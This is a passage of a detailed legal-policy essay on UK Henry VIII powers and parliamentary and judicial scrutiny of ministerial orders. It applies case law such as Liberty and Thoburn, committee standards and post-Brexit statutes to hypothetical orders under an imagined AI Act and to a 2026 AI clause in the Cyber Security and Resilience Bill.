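On appeal, the government's barrister argued that the minister could choose any definition that was "linguistically tenable". The Court of Appeal held that this definition was not. Lord Justice Underhill thought that "minor" implies a low threshold and "serious" a high one, so the two were incompatible. He added that he would have ruled the same way even if the definition had been linguistically tenable. He thought Parliament was unlikely to have let a minister change a test fundamental to the balance struck in the 1986 Act, particularly when the right to protest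 was at stake and a breach was a crime. And because this Henry VIII power could be read broadly or narrowly, the court should read it narrowly.

The government had a fairly good counterargument. In the Public Order Act 2023, passed only weeks before the regulations, Parliament itself had treated disruption that was "more than minor" as serious for a different set of offences. Underhill replied that Parliament can define a word oddly in its own Acts if it likes, but it doesn't follow that a minister with a power to define the word can do the same.

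Liberty lost on two points. Both courts upheld the regulations' new definition of "community", which covered any group of people affected by a march, wherever they lived. The High Court had also found that the Home Office consulted unfairly, because it discussed the plans with the police but not with anyone who spoke for protesters. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding because there is no general duty to consult on legislation and it regarded the talks with the police as essentially internal to government.

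A minister could therefore probably work out an AI order with developers alone. Unlike the police, developers are not part of the state, but Underhill relied partly on an earlier case in which the court refused to treat talks with insurers as a formal consultation. If Parliament wants the minister to hear from anyone else, it should say so in the Act.

### Three rules, and how much work they do

The rulings support three rules. An order has to serve the purposes of the Act that authorises it. If the power is open to more than one reading, the court adopts the narrower one. A minister can cut back fundamental rights only if Parliament has authorised it in clear words in the Act.

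In the Liberty case, both courts said that the ordinary meaning of "serious" was enough and used the rule about narrow reading only as support, although that rule gets the most attention. The rule is also limited, because Lord Bingham said in an earlier House of Lords case, which Lord Neuberger cited, that judges may not cut a power down by an artificial reading where there is "little room for doubt" about its scope. *Thoburn* is more or less an example, since the power was extremely wide and the traders lost.

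Ministers' assurances are an unreliable substitute for limits in the text. The 1972 promise did not help the traders, and although the promise that the protest threshold would be "clarified, not changed" helped Liberty, the judges used it only to confirm a conclusion they had already reached. An MP who hears a minister promise to use an AI power only for technical updates should ask for an amendment that limits the power to such updates.

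### Why a court can quash an order, and what that costs

British courts cannot quash an Act, because Parliament is sovereign. Under the Human Rights Act they can declare that an Act is incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until someone changes it. A minister has only the powers Parliament has granted, so a judge who quashes an order is enforcing an Act against the minister. This is true even if Parliament has voted to approve the order. Both Houses had approved the protest regulations, but the High Court refused to review them less strictly for that reason.

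This weakens the claim that orders are faster. The protest regulations took effect just over four months after the Lords rejected the same policy in a bill. But their validity remained uncertain until the Court of Appeal ruled on 2 May 2025, almost 23 months after ministers made them. The Online Safety Bill spent less time than that in Parliament, and no court could quash the resulting Act.

The regulations kept operating while the Home Office appealed because the judges suspended the reversal of the measures, according to The Guardian (2025). The main harm from litigation is therefore often the risk that a rule people have already acted on turns out to be invalid, rather than delay. If a court quashed an order that had lowered the compute threshold, developers might have spent heavily on tests they never needed to run. The harm could be worse if a minister raised the threshold and a developer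 then released a model's weights for download without testing it. A court that later restored the old threshold could not recall the downloaded copies.

The risk of legal challenge also lasts for years. In *Thoburn*, the defendant in a prosecution that began in 2000 challenged regulations made in 1994. In *Oakley*, the regulations were challenged during a private dispute between competitors. An AI developer facing a large fine would have good reason to bring a similar challenge, and the money to fund it.

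An order that is clearly within the power can still fail on other grounds. In a 2026 case about proportionality, a court struck down the Home Secretary's ban on the group Palestine Action, but the Court of Appeal restored it less than four months later (Solicitors Journal, *Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling*, 2026).

Even so, an order is usually no slower than an Act. Most orders probably never face a serious challenge. The risk is greatest for orders near the limits of the power, and a minister trying to apply an old AI Act to a new kind of system will often be near those limits.

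### The imagined orders in court

The threshold order, which changes 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, would probably survive a legal challenge, because a number of operations, unlike the word "serious", has no ordinary meaning for a minister to contradict. The order would be safer if the power expressly mentioned the figure. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the threshold was fundamental to the balance Parliament struck, and that argument gets stronger as the change gets bigger. A cut to 10²⁰ would bring in small university projects, and an increase that left no existing model covered would in effect repeal Part 2. Either would be hard to defend as keeping the duties effective.

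The scope order is consistent with the purpose of the Act because it defines systems by what they do, but its wording is too broad. It covers any system that operates "software, accounts or payments without the user's approval of each step", which literally includes a bank's system for monthly direct debits. Parliament can't have contemplated safety tests for those. A court might interpret the words narrowly or quash the order, and the minister could avoid the question by limiting the order to AI systems.

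Now suppose that the Act requires developers to report any incident that causes "serious harm", and that a minister may make regulations about the meaning of that term. The minister makes this order:

> In section 9 (duty to report incidents), at the end insert: "Harm is serious if it is more than minor."

This would almost certainly fail. One of Underhill's reasons, the right to protest, would not apply, but he thought the ordinary meaning of "serious" was enough by itself. The minister would have a much better chance by listing examples, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment or the loss of someone's life savings.

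A minister would have more room to redefine "AI system". The term is closer to "community", which the government argued had no established meaning and the courts let it define broadly. A minister could probably extend "AI system" to several models working together, but not to ordinary spreadsheets. This matters in practice because section 216A of the Online Safety Act lets ministers amend some of that Act's definitions.

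The new-power order, which would let a regulator halt training, already breaks the two-year limit on prison sentences. Even without that limit, the order would depend on the general words of section 40, which allow regulations to "do anything that an Act could do". *Thoburn* helps the minister, since the Court read similar words at face value and upheld the traders' convictions. But in *Thoburn* the directive had settled what the law should be, whereas this order would add a power and a serious crime that Parliament had never considered. A court following the two later cases would probably hold that this needed an Act.

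Parliament could remove the doubt by stating in section 40 that regulations may give the regulator power to halt training and may create offences carrying up to five years in prison. The order would then probably survive a legal challenge, because judges can hold a minister only to the limits in an Act.

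## The tests parliamentary committees apply, and how well scrutiny works

The best time to object to a Henry VIII clause is while it is still part of a bill. Two House of Lords committees do much of the scrutiny at that stage. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee (DPRRC) reports on the powers that bills give to ministers, usually just before the Lords go through the text line by line. The Constitution Committee looks more generally at how bills affect the constitution. Neither can block a clause, and the government can reject their advice.

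### The committees' standards

In 1929 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Hewart, attacked ministers' growing powers in *The New Despotism*. One of his examples was a 1925 Act that let a minister modify the Act itself to remove difficulties in bringing it into operation. The government then appointed the Donoughmore Committee, which reported in 1932. It saw "definite advantages" in delegation, according to the DPRRC's *Democracy Denied?* (2021), but thought a minister should have to justify a Henry VIII clause "up to the hilt" and show it was "demonstrably essential". It also accepted emergency powers, as long as they didn't suspend Parliament's normal control for longer than the emergency required.

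This test is strict but vague, because a minister who wants to keep up with AI will say that speed is essential.

The Lords set up the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee (DPRRC) in 1992, after ministers began asking for Henry VIII clauses much more often. In its first report on the subject, in 1993, the committee accepted these clauses for updating lists, raising sums in line with inflation and tidying up other Acts after a change in the law. It did not accept them "simply for convenience", and it put section 2(2) of the European Communities Act 1972 at the extreme end of the range of such clauses.

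In its 2018 report *The Legislative Process*, the Constitution Committee accepted delegated powers only where the government can clearly anticipate and define how ministers will use them. It said that ministers cannot justify a wide power "solely by the need for speed and flexibility", and that not having decided on a policy is no reason to ask for one. It called creating criminal offences through delegated powers "constitutionally unacceptable".

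The requirement to anticipate how ministers will use a power is hard to meet for AI. A power to change a compute threshold meets it, because a minister can be fairly sure the threshold will need changing without knowing what the new figure should be. But a minister who wants a general power because nobody can predict AI is more or less admitting that they can't meet the requirement.

In *Democracy Denied?*, the DPRRC argued that an Act should contain the main policy and leave only the details of implementation to ministers. The committee also revised its guidance for departments, which have to justify each power in a memorandum published with the bill. It judges a power by what any future government could do with it, whatever the current government intends. It expects the affirmative procedure for Henry VIII powers unless the department gives a good reason for another procedure, and it dislikes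 clauses that let ministers choose the procedure, as section 2(2) did. It wants the maximum sentence for an offence set in the Act and sub-delegation tightly limited.

Departments often cite precedents for the powers they seek. Under the guidance, a precedent also carries less weight if it is older than the committee, or if the government added it to a bill too late for the committee to examine it. Section 2(2) predates the committee, so it is a weak precedent for a new AI power. Section 216A of the Online Safety Act may be weak too, since it began as a late amendment.

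The DPRRC has occasionally asked for a Henry VIII clause. The Domestic Abuse Bill left ministers to define a "specified offence" entirely in regulations. The committee wanted the bill to list the offences and let ministers amend the list, so that Parliament could at least debate the first version. An AI Act could list the kinds of system it covers in the same way.

### The government's own standards

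Lord Hermer, the Attorney General and the government's chief legal adviser, argued in the *Attorney General's 2024 Bingham Lecture on the rule of law* that the balance between Acts and secondary legislation had "weighed too heavily in favour of delegated powers" (Hermer, 2024). He called secondary legislation indispensable, but wanted departments to think harder about whether each power was justified and what safeguards it needed.

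The government's own bills made this less convincing. RevDem's *Practicing What They Preach(ed)?* (2025), a commentary on the lecture, criticises ministers for introducing both the Employment Rights Bill and the Product Regulation and Metrology Bill as "framework" bills. These, also called skeleton bills, consist mostly of powers and leave the policy to later regulations.

In September 2025 the UK government published a Delegated Legislation Toolkit as an appendix to its *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), which officials follow when they prepare bills. Under the toolkit, the more significant a legal change is, the stronger the presumption that it belongs in an Act. It also says officials should not take powers because they ran out of time to develop a policy, or "just in case".

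The Toolkit also gives examples of acceptable Henry VIII powers, two of which fit AI well. The first is a power that ministers may need to amend detail that Parliament could have left to regulations but put in the Act to help the reader. The threshold order, which changes the compute figure, is of this kind. The second is a power to add new cases to an Act's legal framework where the policy would otherwise fail, for instance because technology is changing rapidly. This fits the scope order, which adds agents to the Act.

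The new-power order, which lets a regulator halt training and creates a five-year prison sentence, fits neither. But the government's standard for new crimes is looser than the Constitution Committee's. Under the Toolkit, powers to create general criminal offences should be exceptional, but powers to create "regulatory offences" can be acceptable with safeguards, such as a maximum sentence in the Act and a precise description of the conduct. A minister might well describe ignoring a notice to stop training as a regulatory offence.

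The Toolkit is guidance, not law, so ministers can depart from it. *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, a Hansard Society briefing (England and Fox, 2026), accused the government of departing from it over the AI power within six months.

### Questions to ask about a clause

A legislator could turn these standards into seven questions:

1. Does the Act settle the main policy and leave only details to the minister?
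2. Can the minister describe a likely use of the power, or is it there "just in case"?
3. What could a future minister with different aims do under the same words?
4. Could an order create a crime or restrict people's rights, and does the Act cap the sentence?
5. Could an order give someone else a power to make law?
6. Do both Houses have to approve every order that amends an Act?
7. Does the power ever expire?

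The Hansard Society's *Delegated powers toolkit*, a checklist for legislators, includes the more basic question of whether a clause delegates law-making power at all. This can be hard to tell. The DPRRC found bills that let ministers issue "guidance", "directions" or "determinations" that people had to obey, often with no role for Parliament. An AI bill could easily do the same by requiring developers to follow whatever testing guidance the minister publishes.

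Section 40 of the imagined AI Act passes some of the tests and fails others. The Act settles the main duties, a minister could easily describe a likely use of the power, and the Schedule 2 limits deal with sub-delegation and prison sentences. But the same wording would let a future minister release most developers from the Act, orders need not go to a vote, and the power never expires. The DPRRC would almost certainly object.

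### Whether a vote in both Houses is a real check

The usual concession to critics is the affirmative procedure, which guarantees a vote in each House, but those votes rarely defeat the government. The Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979. According to the DPRRC, the government lost only six votes on instruments in the Lords from 1968 to 2021, and two of those only delayed the instrument. Many instruments never get a vote. The Hansard Society's *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025), submitted as evidence to a Scottish Parliament committee, estimates that ministers sign about two thirds of instruments into law before Parliament receives them.

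A low rejection rate doesn't prove that scrutiny fails. Most instruments are routine, and a minister who expects opposition can withdraw and revise a draft without this counting as a rejection. The cases in which the Lords did object are more informative.

In October 2015 the Lords debated regulations to cut tax credits, which were payments to families and workers on low incomes. Peers voted by 310 to 99 against rejecting the regulations. But they also voted, by 307 to 277 and 289 to 272, not to consider them until the government had met certain conditions. One was a scheme to protect existing claimants for at least three years. The Chancellor, George Osborne, dropped the cuts the following month.

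The government also asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Leader of the Lords, to review the House's powers over instruments. He recommended a procedure that would let the Commons override the Lords. Three Lords committees, including the DPRRC, replied that he had been asked the wrong question, because the Lords had challenged the government and not the Commons. In December 2016 the government decided not to legislate, but warned that it might if peers kept voting against instruments that MPs had approved. (By November 2025 Strathclyde was chairing the Constitution Committee, where he worried about skeleton bills that let ministers "think on the hoof".)

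A vote in the Lords can stop a minister, at least on a subject that millions of people care about. But peers are wary of using a power they might lose, and a joint committee of both Houses concluded in 2006 that the Lords should reject statutory instruments only in exceptional circumstances. Peers often pass a "regret motion" instead, which has no legal effect. In 2021 they passed one against a set of coronavirus regulations by 221 to 211, but the regulations went ahead.

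The Constitution Committee concluded that without a genuine risk of defeat, Parliament is doing "little more than rubber-stamping". That judgement seems right for the Commons but slightly too harsh for the Lords. An AI order that changed one figure would probably attract much less attention than cuts to tax credits.

### Why members cannot amend instruments

Parliament could let its members amend instruments, as it did in the Census Act 1920 and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but these Acts are rare exceptions.

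Part of the reason is that the two Houses consider an instrument separately and, unlike with a bill, have no way to settle differences. If both could amend it, they might approve different versions. An amendment might also go beyond the minister's power and leave the instrument open to challenge in court.

The Constitution Committee did not propose to change this. It wanted ministers to listen to objections and to withdraw and replace faulty drafts. It said a defeat need be neither "momentous nor fatal", because the minister can lay a revised version. That is true, but a minister who is sure of winning the vote has little reason to revise a draft.

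The scope order, for example, is worded so broadly that it covers a bank's system for monthly direct debits. If it were a clause in a bill, an MP could propose limiting it to AI systems. MPs can't amend an order, so those who support regulating agents have to accept the mistake or vote against the whole order.

### The case for wide powers

Jessica De Mounteney, the First Parliamentary Counsel, heads the office that drafts government bills. In the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Lord Griffiths, who had worked on the Online Safety Act, asked her whether laws could be "nimbler", and gave AI as an example. She agreed that bills in some areas are often out of date by the time they pass. Her main answer was that making laws more agile almost inevitably means Parliament does not fully scrutinise every change.

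The argument for wide powers is that technology changes quickly, as AI clearly does. The objection is that only some of the law needs to change as quickly. A compute threshold can go out of date within a year, but the answer to whether developers should face prison changes much more slowly. Defenders can reply that nobody knows in advance which parts of the law will fail, and that a new kind of system may need a new kind of duty.

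Even some critics partly accept this. The Hansard Society thinks framework bills are occasionally necessary in fields like AI, because Parliament has no quicker way to revise Acts step by step. In 2018 the DPRRC accepted wide powers over electric vehicle charging points, then a new technology, but asked for tighter definitions. One of the Hansard Society's tests for a framework bill is whether it contains an initial set of rules and a power to update them. This seems a good compromise, and it gives ministers much less power than letting them do anything an Act could do.

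Another premise is that parliamentary time is scarce. The government had introduced 49 bills by November 2025 in the session that began in July 2024, and others are always waiting. England and Fox reply that a short bill on one subject could pass within weeks or even days. De Mounteney thought small bills were a good idea in theory, but pointed out that each must go through every stage, so ten one-clause bills would take longer than one bill with ten clauses. People would also lobby MPs and peers to add other aspects of AI to a small bill.

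She is probably right that a minister would hesitate to introduce a bill just to change a single number. But members' freedom to raise other problems is also one of the main benefits of a bill. Parliament passes a Finance Act almost every year to keep tax law up to date, and could do something similar for AI if a government were willing to make the time. A bill rushed through in days would get little scrutiny, although members could still amend it.

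Defenders of wide powers also say that technical detail needs expertise in AI, which most MPs lack. The DPRRC has called part of this argument a false choice, because Parliament can decide the main rules without putting every detail in the Act. It has told ministers that Parliament "is not allergic to matters of detail". The officials who would advise a minister on an order can also advise on a bill, and a bill committee can take evidence from outside experts.

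The argument for delegation is stronger when it rests on experts' need to keep updating their advice, as the AI Security Institute does when models become too capable for its existing tests. That is a good reason to delegate test methods and thresholds, but not the decision about how much risk the public should accept, on which machine learning specialists have no special authority.

The last premise is that Parliament loses little by delegating because it keeps a vote. Judging by Parliament's record, this is the weakest part of the case. Parliament could start rejecting more instruments, but in the Commons this would usually require MPs to vote against their own party's ministers.

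Taken together, these arguments justify letting ministers change figures and lists quickly. They do much less for the general words of section 40.

### The Hansard Society's proposal

The Hansard Society would rather improve the scrutiny of instruments than rely on narrower powers. At present, Parliament fixes the scrutiny procedure when it passes the Act, often years before anyone knows what a particular instrument will contain. The Society wants Parliament to choose the level of scrutiny once it can see the instrument.

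Under the Hansard Society's model, as described in 2025, ministers would lay almost every instrument in draft. A new office of specialist staff would analyse each one, and a joint committee of both Houses would sort them into two groups. Most would go into Group A, for instruments that raise no important issues, and ministers could make these into law immediately. The rest would go into Group B and be examined by a permanent Commons committee, which could question ministers, officials and outside experts.

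MPs would still be unable to amend the text of an instrument, but they could amend the motion to approve it, so that approval depended on the minister first making a specified change. The Lords could ask the Commons to "think again" before approving an instrument. If this request replaced the Lords' power to reject instruments, it would somewhat resemble Strathclyde's recommendation, and peers might reasonably object.

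The Hansard Society thinks Henry VIII powers would need no extra safeguards under this system, which seems too optimistic. A government with a Commons majority could vote down every condition it disliked, and England and Fox present the fact that the government could still win approval as a feature of the plan. The plan would be an improvement, because ministers would have to defend their choices in more detail and in public. It was still a proposal in March 2026.

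The sorting committee could easily put the threshold order in Group A, because replacing 10²⁶ with 10²⁵ looks like a technical update, even though it might bring many more companies under the Act. If the committee put it in Group B, MPs could ask the AI Security Institute whether models trained with 10²⁵ operations are dangerous, and ask smaller developers what the tests would cost. They might then approve the order on condition that it gave those developers a year to prepare.

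The scope order would benefit most. MPs could approve it on condition that the minister limited it to AI systems, which would fix the problem with direct debits and keep the rules on agents. This might add some weeks, but probably far less time than a court case about the same words would take.

MPs could also make their approval of the order creating the new power conditional on removing the prison sentence. But they would still be deciding whether the state may stop a company from training a model, and they could only attach conditions to a motion, with no power to rewrite the order's text.

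## The powers that replaced section 2(2), from Brexit to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers lost the power in section 2(2) at the end of 2020, but most of the law they had made under it remained in force. Parliament has since replaced the power piece by piece. Two Brexit Acts gave ministers powers to repair or replace inherited EU law, but the main ones have expired. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is in its last stages in Parliament, provide for new rules instead, and ministers could use either to regulate some AI systems.

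### Regulations without a power to amend them

Secondary legislation normally lapses when Parliament repeals the Act it was made under. Section 2 of the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* prevented this by saving the regulations made under the 1972 Act, and section 7 kept their status as secondary legislation. But ministers no longer had the power they would have used to amend them.

Ministers used section 2(2), for example, to make the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which implemented an EU directive on cyber security. The regulations require operators of essential services, such as electricity and water, and some digital businesses, such as cloud providers, to secure their systems and report serious incidents. In 2019 ministers could have tried to extend these duties to outside companies that run other organisations' IT by making another section 2(2) instrument, if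 they could relate the change to the directive. By 2021 they would have needed an Act, even though the original rules had never been in a bill.

Much product safety law had the same origin, including the rules on toys, electrical equipment and industrial machinery. In 2023 the EU adopted new machinery rules that cover safety components whose behaviour can change through machine learning. Those rules would have applied here automatically if the UK had still been a member, but the older ones stayed in British law.

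The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has been in development for more than five years, according to Martin (2026) in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. Martin also quotes the Lords National Resilience Committee's finding that the government's legislative programme "is not keeping pace" with the problems the committee had identified.

But section 2(2) would not have saved all of that time. The European Commission proposed a replacement for the cyber directive in December 2020. The EU adopted it two years later and gave member states until October 2024 to implement it, a deadline most missed. A British minister with section 2(2) would have spent most of those years waiting for the EU. The repeal probably explains some of the delay, and the rest came from settling the policy and finding time for a bill.

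### Section 8 of the 2018 Act: repairing inherited law

After the UK left the EU, parts of the law it had inherited no longer made sense. A rule might require a British company to report to a European agency that no longer had any role in the UK. Section 8 of the 2018 Act let ministers fix such problems by regulations that could do anything an Act could do, which made it a wide Henry VIII clause.

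The section 8 power was broadly worded, but ministers could use it only to deal with a failure of the inherited law to operate effectively, or some other deficiency in it, "arising from the withdrawal of the United Kingdom from the EU". Section 8(2) listed the kinds of deficiency, such as references to EU bodies and arrangements that no longer applied. Ministers could add kinds by regulations, but those still had to arise from withdrawal.

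Section 8(4) limited the power further by providing that inherited law was not deficient "merely because" it lacked a change that the EU made after exit. A minister could have used section 8 to replace a reference to a European agency in the British machinery rules, but not to add the new EU provisions on machine learning. Nor did the power cover gaps caused by advances in technology, because those gaps do not arise from Brexit.

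The Act kept three of the four Schedule 2 limits. Regulations still could not impose taxes, and now they could not impose fees either. They also could not make retrospective provision or create a "relevant criminal offence", meaning one punishable by more than two years in prison, the same limit as in 1972. The Act did not repeat the separate, lower ceilings for cases in the magistrates' courts.

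Parliament largely dropped the fourth limit, the ban on sub-delegation. Section 8(6) let ministers transfer the functions of EU bodies to British public authorities, including the function of "making an instrument of a legislative character". Ministers needed this power because European agencies had been writing a great deal of technical detail and somebody in Britain had to take over. It is a useful precedent for giving an AI regulator power to make technical rules, but a limited one, because section 8(6) only transferred existing powers.

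Section 8 also had exclusions that the 1972 Act lacked. Ministers could not use it to create a public authority, to amend the Human Rights Act or, with narrow exceptions, to amend the Acts that set up devolved government in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. After *Thoburn*, lawyers could argue about which Acts a general power to amend covers. A list of protected Acts settles most of that argument in advance, and an AI Act could easily include one.

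The original Act gave ministers the section 8 power for two years from exit day. Parliament later counted the two years from the end of the transition period, so the power expired at the end of 2022. A sunset made sense because there were only so many references to European agencies to remove. Choosing an expiry date for an AI power would be harder because the need for it wouldn't end.

### Section 14 of the 2023 Act: replacing the law without adding burdens

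Section 14 of the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 let ministers revoke inherited secondary legislation outright, replace it with provisions that had the same or similar objectives, or make whatever alternative provision they considered appropriate. They did not have to identify a deficiency, so they could use the power to change policy.

Section 14 gave ministers far less power over Acts than section 2(2) had. It applied only to secondary legislation and to the parts of Acts that secondary legislation had inserted, so ministers could undo some of their own earlier amendments but could not rewrite text that Parliament had passed.

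The main restraint was a limit on burdens. A minister had to consider that the changes made under section 14 in a particular subject area, taken together, did not increase the regulatory burden, which the Act defined broadly to include financial cost, administrative inconvenience and obstacles to innovation or profitability. For example, a minister who wanted to require safety tests for machines that learn would have had to remove a burden of similar weight from the same subject area, because the tests would cost manufacturers money. Relaxing the rules would not have required an offset.

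This makes section 14 a poor template for AI law, where ministers may need to tighten some rules and relax others as they learn what models can do. It would have let ministers raise the imagined compute threshold, which releases developers from duties, much more readily than lower it. The power ended on 23 June 2026.

Ministers could propose the negative procedure for many section 14 instruments, but Parliament added a check: committees first examined the proposal and could recommend a vote. In the Lords, this was the job of the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, whose terms of reference, printed in its *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026), cover drafts laid under sections 12 and 14. This is a modest version of the sorting that the Hansard Society wants for nearly all instruments.

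The table sets section 8 and section 14 against the four limits in Schedule 2, with the expiry dates added.

| Limit | Section 2(2), 1972 | Section 8, 2018 | Section 14, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | Not allowed | Not allowed, nor fees | Not allowed |
| Backdating | Not allowed | Not allowed | No express ban |
| Giving others power to make law | Not allowed, with exceptions | Allowed for functions of EU bodies | Only if similar to a power in the law replaced |
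| New crimes | Up to two years in prison | Up to two years in prison | Only if similar to a crime in the law replaced |
| Expiry | None | End of 2022 | 23 June 2026 |

Courts presume that general words do not authorise retrospective law, so the missing ban on backdating matters less than it may seem. Section 14 set no maximum sentence, but any new offence had to resemble an existing one. If the imagined AI Act had this rule, a minister could restate an existing offence of hiding test results when replacing the duty it enforces. The new-power order would fail whatever sentence it set, because the Act contains no offence resembling continued training in breach of a notice.

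Section 15 of the 2023 Act is less well known but more relevant to AI. It lets ministers modify inherited secondary legislation to take account of changes in technology or developments in scientific understanding. The June 2026 deadline does not apply to it, so ministers already have a standing power to update part of the statute book as technology changes.

The power is probably less useful than it sounds. It covers only law inherited from the EU, and the words "take account of" suggest adjusting a rule rather than building a new regime. A minister could plausibly use it to replace an obsolete encryption standard in the cyber rules. The minister would find it much harder to describe extending those rules to a new class of companies as taking account of a change in technology, particularly if the companies had existed all along.

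### The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025

The Product Regulation and Metrology Act, which became law in July 2025, filled the gap in product safety. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations about the marketing or use of products to reduce the risks they present, including dangers to people's health and safety and to property, or to make sure that they work efficiently and effectively. Regulations can also treat a product as meeting a British requirement if it meets the matching EU one, so ministers can still follow EU rules but no longer have to.

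The Act covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, because it defines a product as a tangible item that results from a method of production. This excludes a chatbot that people use through a website. Regulations about a household robot can deal with its software, since the software largely determines whether the robot is dangerous. Ministers could therefore use the Act to copy the EU's provisions on machines that learn, which was impossible under section 8 and awkward under section 14. The Act excludes some products, including medical devices, for which ministers have a separate power under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021. That power would usually cover an AI system that reads X-rays.

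In October 2024 the DPRRC concluded that the bill shifted power from Parliament to ministers to an unacceptable extent. The committee called it a skeleton bill. It contained almost nothing about what the rules on any product would be, and there were no directives to supply that detail, as there had been under section 2(2).

The government responded by amending the bill to require consultation before ministers make regulations, and votes in both Houses on more of those regulations. These changes improve the process but don't answer the committee's main complaint, because ministers still decide the policy. The consultation duty is still useful because, after the Liberty case, a manufacturer or consumer group could not have insisted on consultation without it.

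The Act doesn't restore the Schedule 2 limits as a whole. Regulations can create criminal offences and give functions to the authorities that enforce the rules, and the power has no sunset. The main limits are instead the purposes for which regulations can be made and the definition of a product.

Both would stop most of the imagined orders. The threshold order would fail because a trained model is not a tangible item, so regulations under the Act could not set a compute threshold for models in general. Such regulations could, however, change a number that applies to a physical product, such as the force a robot arm may use near people.

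The scope order, which adds agents, would only partly succeed. Regulations could cover an agent inside a robot that might injure someone or start a fire. An agent that runs on a website and spends its user's savings is outside the Act. If the same agent were built into a smart speaker, a lawyer could argue that money is property and that the speaker endangers it, but a court might well think that Parliament meant physical damage.

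The order made under the new power fails completely. Training a model is neither marketing a product nor using one, so the Act gives a minister no basis for halting it, whether or not the order carries a prison sentence.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). The Bill updates the 2018 cyber regulations and gives ministers a power to keep updating them. A briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, lists data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and "critical suppliers" as the main additions to the regime.

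Unlike the bill on product safety, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets out much of its policy in its own text. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a company must send an initial notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Data centres and digital and managed service providers must also tell customers who are likely to have been harmed. The duties cover incidents that compromise a system's security even if the service keeps running. MPs and peers could debate each of these points and propose different deadlines or a different set of companies.

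The updating power in clause 29 lets the Secretary of State make regulations about the security and resilience of the network and information systems that essential activities rely on. That purpose does limit the power, but it is a permanent aim that ministers can always say needs more work, whereas section 8 described a finite task. Travers Smith notes that many of the Bill's reforms need secondary legislation before they take effect, so ministers will be writing regulations from the start.

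The duties, definitions and lists of regulated sectors are mostly in the 2018 regulations, which are secondary legislation, so a minister can change them with an ordinary power, without amending an Act. The Bill itself inserts new text into those regulations. Most of the power the Bill gives ministers is therefore outside its Henry VIII clauses, and how far clause 29 can amend Acts matters less than one might expect.

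Members of both Houses tried to change who the Bill covers. In the Lords, an amendment from Lord Birt, printed in UK Parliament's amendment paper for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have extended it to people who create, distribute or support software. The amendment is more or less a scope order, but other peers could have proposed narrowing it, for example to leave out hobbyists who give their code away. They will not be able to propose such changes to regulations under clause 29.

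### The AI clause of October 2026

The DPRRC reported on the Bill on 21 July 2026, in its *7th Report* (2026), which also covered eight other bills. By early September the government had proposed further powers, in amendments that would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, according to Townsend (2026) in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, told MPs that the government was considering how the Bill could deal with AI cyber risks and loss of control, where AI systems act outside human direction. The examples in Narayan's statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), included finding and reporting near misses and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them. Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the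 operators who would have to carry them out. The government tabled its AI amendment seven days later.

Accounts of the clause differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much larger power, which would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, and let it require developers to test their models and penalise those that refused.

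Both descriptions could be accurate, because the government is describing what it plans to do first and Smith is describing what the wording would allow. By the DPRRC's standards, Parliament should be asking about the wording.

Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could come under the regime as a critical supplier, wherever in the world it is based. This could apply even to a developer that released its model's weights for anyone to download. The government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* had proposed that regulators should designate critical suppliers. A regulator could then bring a developer into the regime by designating that one company, without any instrument going before Parliament.

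The reach over foreign companies is the least surprising part, because the most capable models come from American and Chinese developers and a power limited to British companies would cover very few of them. Smith worries that developers will respond by releasing their models later in Britain, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU already has an AI Act, so the four-point gap is perhaps a very rough guide to the effect heavier regulation might have, although other laws also cause delays. Even a short delay could be serious for a hospital or a bank trying to fix its software before attackers find the flaws.

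The government's best argument is that Britain depends on the companies' cooperation to test their models. Narayan said that the country cannot rely only on the companies to assess the risks of their own products, and described weeks of work with them and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models. If this access has to be negotiated, a developer could presumably withdraw it. A legal power to require testing would give the Institute a fallback. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a month after the government tabled the clause, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation.

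The government has also partly addressed fears about what happens to the information. According to Telecompaper, it committed to sharing the information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would probably reassure American developers more than Chinese ones.

Smith's complaint about scrutiny is harder to answer. The clause arrived at what Smith calls the last substantive stage for amendments, almost three months after the DPRRC's July report, so the report could not have examined it. Smith expected one day of debate, the following Monday, to be the only real chance to scrutinise it in either House. That was slightly too pessimistic, because the Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November. But at that stage no committee of MPs takes evidence or goes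 through the clause line by line. Consultation on the later regulations is a weak substitute, because it happens after Parliament has granted the power and the minister can disregard the replies.

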